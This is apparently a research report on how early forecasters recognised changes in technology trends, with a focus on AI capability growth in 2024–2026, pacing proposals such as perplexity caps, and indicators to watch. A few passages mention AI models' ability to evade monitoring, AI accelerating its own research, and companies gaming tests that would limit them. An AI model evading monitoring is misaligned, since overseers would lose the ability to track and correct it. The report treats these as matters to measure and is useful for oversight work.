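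*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) comes closer to a comparison over time. It sets horizons extrapolated from the ECI against figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because real work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks and insiders finish the same work faster than METR's newcomers. More importantly, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. But the comparison covers only four months and relies on extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones.

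If the gap is growing, the headline measures describe only part of AI progress, as clock speed once did for computers. Faster progress on checkable work could still matter a great deal, because much of AI research is writing and testing code.

### The dates of recognition

| Kind of recognition | Date | Lag from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | March 2025, METR's note of a possible speed-up | 6 months |
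| First costly decision | None found | |
| Forecast revision | January 2026, METR's version 1.1 | 16 months |

The lags are measured from the first reasoning model, on the assumption that the bend began then. METR's note was a weak first warning because it described the change only as a possibility. AI companies spent heavily on reinforcement learning, but that spending helped cause the bend and was not a response to it. METR's January revision was partial, since its estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at seven months. Epoch AI's test followed three months later.

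Collecting enough data took about a year of the 16-month lag. Progress may have sped up again in October 2025, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecast 13 months after that, on evidence from a single company.

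## Which signs came first, and their counterparts in frontier AI

METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to find the speed-up of late 2025, which public charts did not clearly show. Insiders also had better evidence in several older cases. Outsiders had to rely on indirect signs, some of which worked much better than others.

### The cases side by side

The lag in this table runs from the bend to the forecast revision.

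| Trend and bend | First warning | First costly decision | Forecast revision | Lag | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speeds, 2004 | 1999 | May 2004 | 2007 | 3 years | Power per chip |
| Aircraft speed records, 1965 | 1968 | 1959 | No standard forecast | | Orders for Mach 3 aircraft |
| Airliner speeds, about 1958 | 1968 | 1971 | 1999 | 41 years | Spending on test facilities |
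| Solar installations, 2026 | December 2025 | None found | November 2026 | Under a year | China's new power-pricing rules |
| US productivity, 1973 | 1972 | None found | 1974–79 | 1 to 6 years | None found |
| US productivity, 1995 | 1995–97 | September 1996 | 2000 | 5 years | High-tech orders and profits |
| US productivity, 2005 | 2007 | None found | 2007 | 2 years | Pay growth, unreliably |
| Transistor density (Intel), 2012 | 2013 | 2016 | 2016 | 4 years | Months between generations |
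| Cost per transistor, 2012 | 2012 | 2018 | 2016 | 4 years | Cost of processing silicon |
| AI training compute, 2017 | July 2018 | None found | February 2022 | 4 years | Cost of the largest run |
| AI capability, September 2024 | March 2025 | None found | January 2026 | 16 months | Reasoning models |
| AI capability, October 2025 | April 2025 | Autumn 2026 | November 2026 | 13 months | AI's part in AI research |

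The solar row and the last row are provisional. Solar installations have fallen for only one year, and the October 2025 date comes from METR's study of a single company. *AI 2027* counts as the warning in the last row because it forecast that AI would speed up its own development, although its numbers for 2025 were too high. Dario Amodei, who heads the company METR studied, put the change much later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

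The 2024 bend has no agreed date either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on Epoch AI's index, where the rate of progress rose 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, where the rate rose 40%.

### Decisions came early, forecasts came late

Six rows have both a costly decision and a forecast revision. In three of them the decision clearly came first: Intel dropped Tejas three years before the roadmap changed, Congress ended the American supersonic airliner 28 years before NASA gave up on one, and the Fed held interest rates more than three years before the Council of Economic Advisers raised its estimate. For Intel's transistor density and for AI in 2026, the two came at about the same time. For transistor cost, the forecast revision came first, as the industry roadmap changed two years before GlobalFoundries abandoned its next generation.

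The table makes costly decisions look like more reliable signs than they are, because it lists only decisions about bends that happened. IBM spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography because experts thought optical lithography was near its limit, and Solyndra built its business on the expectation that silicon would stay expensive. Both expectations were wrong. Intel's engineers were probably responding to chips that already ran too hot, while IBM and Solyndra were betting on obstacles or prices years ahead. A decision is better evidence of a bend when the people making it have measured the problem.

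Five rows have no costly decision. National productivity, for example, has no owner who could cancel it. When a trend bends upward, spending that looks like a response to the bend is often one of its causes, as with reinforcement learning.

Standard forecasters were last, or tied for last, in every row that has a revision except transistor cost. They also tended to revise in steps. The Council cut its estimate three times in the 1970s, and the chip roadmap lowered its clock-speed growth in 2001, in 2007 and again later. The λ rule explains the steps because it spreads the response to a single bend over many years.

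If the trend has not changed and the forecaster weighs the evidence well, a cut to the forecast is little help in predicting the direction of the next revision. After a bend, revisions tend to go the same way, so two or three cuts in a row give readers reason to expect another and to lower their own estimates further than the forecaster has. A run of cuts is only a hint, since the roadmap's 2005 revision and the Council's 1983 revision both went in the wrong direction.

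Solar power is an exception. The IEA recognized the 2026 decline within the year, but it had forecast a slowdown for two decades before one came, and a forecaster who always expects a slowdown will recognize a real one quickly.

### Inputs and constraints

In the clearest downward bends, something the technology used up was running out before the headline measure changed. Chips were approaching the most heat that buyers would pay to remove, and the largest AI training run would soon have cost more than any company would spend. The price of silicon was an equally useful sign in the solar case, but it indicated that the stall would end.

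A limit is a poor guide to when a trend will bend if engineers can get around it, as they did with lithography. Gargini's rule of thumb was that a new idea takes about ten years to get from research to the chip factory. So if a limit is less than ten years away and no laboratory has a working substitute, the limit will probably hold. At the time, this test would have separated the limits that held from the ones engineers got around fairly well. In 1999 the power limit was about five years away, and researchers had substitutes for the leaking insulator but no alternative to lowering the voltage.

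### One series or several

Productivity is the only older case in which researchers tested whether several data series reveal a bend sooner than one. Kahn and Rich's three-series model would have caught the acceleration of the 1990s before the Council did, but its later record is worse than it first seemed. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich credited the model with having treated the weak productivity figures of 2004 as temporary. Nine months later, using revised data, the same model dated the start of the slowdown to 2004.

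Extra series help only if their errors are different. If k series are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the noise by

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

Averaging four unrelated series cuts the variance to a quarter of that of a single series. If the series have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, averaging four cuts it only to 0.7, and adding more series can't bring it below 0.6. With four such series, the wait to detect a bend falls by 30% if the noise is a random walk and by about 11% if it is independent scatter. AI benchmarks are probably closer to the correlated example, because companies train the same models for the same kinds of task.

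### A ranking of the indicators

This ranking weighs how early each sign came against how often it misled people.

| Rank | Indicator | Best example | Lead over the headline measure | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quantity nearing a known limit | Power per chip | About 4 years | Cost, power and length of the largest training run |
| 2 | Cancelled or missing orders | Mach 3 aircraft | 4 to 8 years | Delayed or cancelled training runs and products |
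| 3 | Several series with a shared trend | US productivity in the 1990s | Little, but 1 to 2 years ahead of forecasters | Measures with unrelated errors |
| 4 | Time between product generations | Intel | None | Time between model releases |
| 5 | Price of a given performance | Cost per transistor | None | Price of a given benchmark score |
| 6 | Research spending | Aeronautics | About 10 years | Share of computing power spent on research |

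Limits rank first because they can give a rough date as well as a direction, and because outsiders could read a chip's power on its data sheet. Research spending gave earlier warning but ranks last, because NASA interpreted the drop in spending as a pause that more money would end. Each ranking rests on one or two cases, and it is easier to pick an indicator once the outcome is known. For example, anyone who had chosen supply voltage in 1995 would have looked wrong for years.

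### Spending, chips and power at the end of 2026

None of the inputs yet suggests that AI progress is slowing. In November, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, although the largest run it knows of dates from July 2025.

A limit could appear first in electric power. Apart from the effect of longer training runs, the computing power in use at any one time is growing almost threefold a year. Assuming chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, the power supply for the largest run has to double annually. Once runs stop getting longer, around 2027, fivefold annual growth in training compute would take 3.6 times as much power each year. Companies have to arrange power and buildings well ahead, so power contracts signed in 2026 and 2027 are a better guide to 2028 than any benchmark.

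Inputs such as spending are less useful for spotting an acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Spending could stay exactly on trend during such a speed-up.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that auditors check the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. The paper also proposes that companies cut the share for capability research, and estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year. Regular disclosures would also be a good leading indicator,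 since a company has to move the compute before it gets the results.

### Prices and release dates

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which accounts for only a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale, so most of it must come from better methods, smaller models and lower margins.

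How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. In Epoch AI's own example, the price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. Someone who tracked only that test would have a trend line about 70% too steep on a logarithmic scale. Prices are also a weak sign of a bend because a chip shortage could stall them for years, as a silicon shortage did for solar panels, and because companies can stop cutting them, as Intel did with its older processors.

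Companies now release frontier models four or five times as often as before, and the typical improvement between releases has stayed about the same size. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were fourteen months apart, while the record-setting models on METR's chart came two to four months apart from early 2025 to early 2026. The time horizon grew by less than one doubling between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and at the current rate it grows by a little less than one doubling in three months.

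From here on, the interval between model releases will be harder to interpret. Intel's generations came further apart because they were getting harder to make. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices. If releases slow down in 2027, outsiders will need to know whether the models got harder to build or the company chose to hold them back.

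### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reasons he gave were to better secure the model's weights (the trained numbers a thief would want to copy) and to improve the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

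This delay is the nearest thing to a first costly decision in the AI cases. In September, Amodei had said that the faster pace of AI was one of the two things that convinced him companies should slow down. Another cost was that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, according to a reader's reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post.

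OpenAI may have acted first. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It is less clear that the pace of progress was the reason.

Neither decision resembles Intel's cancellation of Tejas, which suggested that progress was getting harder. Anthropic's delay is evidence that insiders think progress is too fast for their safeguards.

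Its effect on the trend will probably be tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a three-day delay would make it about 2% shorter on any given date, and a six-week delay in the whole trend would make it 23% shorter. Nobody could see either effect on a chart, because the top of METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom.

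In the same model, another of Amodei's commitments, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capability research, matters more. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a delay of 37 days for superintelligence. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also ran the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support for Lifland's.

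### Perplexity as a headline measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different headline measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The model assigns a probability p to each fragment of text that actually comes next, and

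loss = −(average of ln p), perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower is better for both. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

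Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

A forecaster who had used perplexity as the headline measure would have missed the bend of 2024. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. METR's time horizon grew from minutes to hours over the same period, because the gains came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that perplexity measures. In late 2024, flat perplexity would have seemed to confirm newspaper reports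 that AI was slowing down.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his figures for OpenAI's models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

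| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but a lower score than either reasoning model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies' models. If it is true of them, perplexity accounts for roughly half of recent progress.

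Kaplan's second drawback is that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every word containing Z a probability of zero. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating or not.

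The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Something similar happened with clock speeds, when engineers who treated the roadmap's figure as a requirement designed transistors that leaked more current. Larsen and colleagues add that companies under a cap would keep finding better methods without using them, and could catch up quickly once the cap ended. They still favor the proposal because it would gain time and could be improved later.

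These objections mostly concern perplexity as a limit, and it works better as a leading indicator. A company knows a model's loss before it starts reinforcement learning, and Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the levels can't be compared between companies, but only the slope matters for finding a bend.

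Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. This fits METR's finding of a second acceleration, and it comes from a different company and a different kind of measurement.

The shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that it is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are small. One possible cause is that OpenAI splits text into fragments differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Longer fragments are fewer and harder to guess, so the loss per fragment rises even if the model is equally good, which could have hidden some improvement. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If it levels off, observers will not know at first whether progress has stalled or the models have already learned most of what is predictable in the text.

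Kaplan instead proposes measuring overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the most useful for tracking the trend and the hardest for outsiders to obtain.

### How to watch a trend

A person could watch for the next bend in AI progress using, for example, METR's 50% time horizon, with a trend that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months.

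1. **Write down the expected line.** It passes through about 127 hours in May 2027 and 400 in November 2027. In practice the line should come from a fit to several recent models, because the latest one may be an outlier, as AlphaGo Zero was.
2. **Write down the scatter.** Suppose that leading models typically miss the line by a factor of 1.5.
3. **Set the alarm in advance.** One simple rule is to raise it when three leading models in a row fall short by more than a factor of 1.5. Each has about a 16% chance of doing so by accident, and three in a row about 0.4%. With six models a year and independent misses, the rule gives a false alarm roughly once in fifty years. If growth went back to doubling every seven months, it would have about an even chance of catching the change within ten months.
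4. **Count the alarms.** A person who watches ten measures for bends in both directions has twenty such rules running and should expect a false alarm every two or three years.
5. **Choose measures whose errors are unrelated.** Perplexity, a capability index, the price of a given score and people's ratings of open-ended work would be a better set than four programming benchmarks.
6. **Keep every forecast with its date and the data behind it.** Overwriting old forecasts hides the run of misses in one direction that marks a wrong trend. METR's revisions of old scores show why the data need keeping too.
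7. **Replace a benchmark before models saturate it.** 53AI, a Chinese AI site, carries an account of a benchmark that asks models to reproduce published research from the original code and data. They went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. If a replacement takes a year to build, work has to start when the best models can still do only a small part of the old test. The two tests should then overlap for several models, so that a change of test does not look like a bend.
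8. **Decide what to check after an alarm.** The usual suspects are a change in measurement, a one-off jump and a temporary shortage. Another two or three models will usually show whether a jump explains the alarm.

METR released longer replacement tasks about six months after it warned about measurements above 16 hours. At the current rate, the horizon grew about threefold during that delay.

### Where the comparison with older technologies is weak

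Researchers measure AI progress more often than anyone measured aircraft or productivity, so they should recognize a bend sooner. They have in calendar time, as METR took 16 months and the chip roadmap took three years. But AI also changes faster, so a shorter delay can produce a larger error. Forecasts that kept to a seven-month doubling time for those 16 months ended up too low by a factor of about 4.5. The chip roadmap projected 17% annual growth for three years after clock speeds had stopped rising, and ended up too high by a factor of 1.6. Frequent measurement also helps less if the errors for successive models are correlated.

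The public sees the strongest models late or not at all, just as Intel's customers did not test its prototypes. Disclosure has improved. Both companies have now published loss curves, and Kaplan, in his reply, supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. But the evidence is still partial, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

A more serious difference is that developers train their models towards the tests. Intel did something similar when it split instructions into ever shorter steps, which raised the advertised clock speed by more than it raised performance. The usual remedy is to keep test material secret, as OpenAI does with the code it uses to measure perplexity. That works while the results are only for information. Once they determine what a company may build, the company has a reason to influence them, and someone outside has to check them.

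AI may also speed up its own development, and no older case has a close parallel. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, made partly with AI, could come as early as 2027. This weakens the top-ranked indicator. Limits held in the older cases partly because a substitute took about ten years to reach the factory. But a better training method can be in use within months, and AI that does research could shorten that further.

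Even with better methods, companies still face physical limits. They need power stations, and they need computing power to test new ideas. So the ranking is probably more reliable for a slowdown than for a speed-up. The best early sign of a speed-up is a direct measurement of how much faster research is going inside the companies, and at the end of 2026 METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main public example. In 2027, Lorica intends to watch how much of the work of developing models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.
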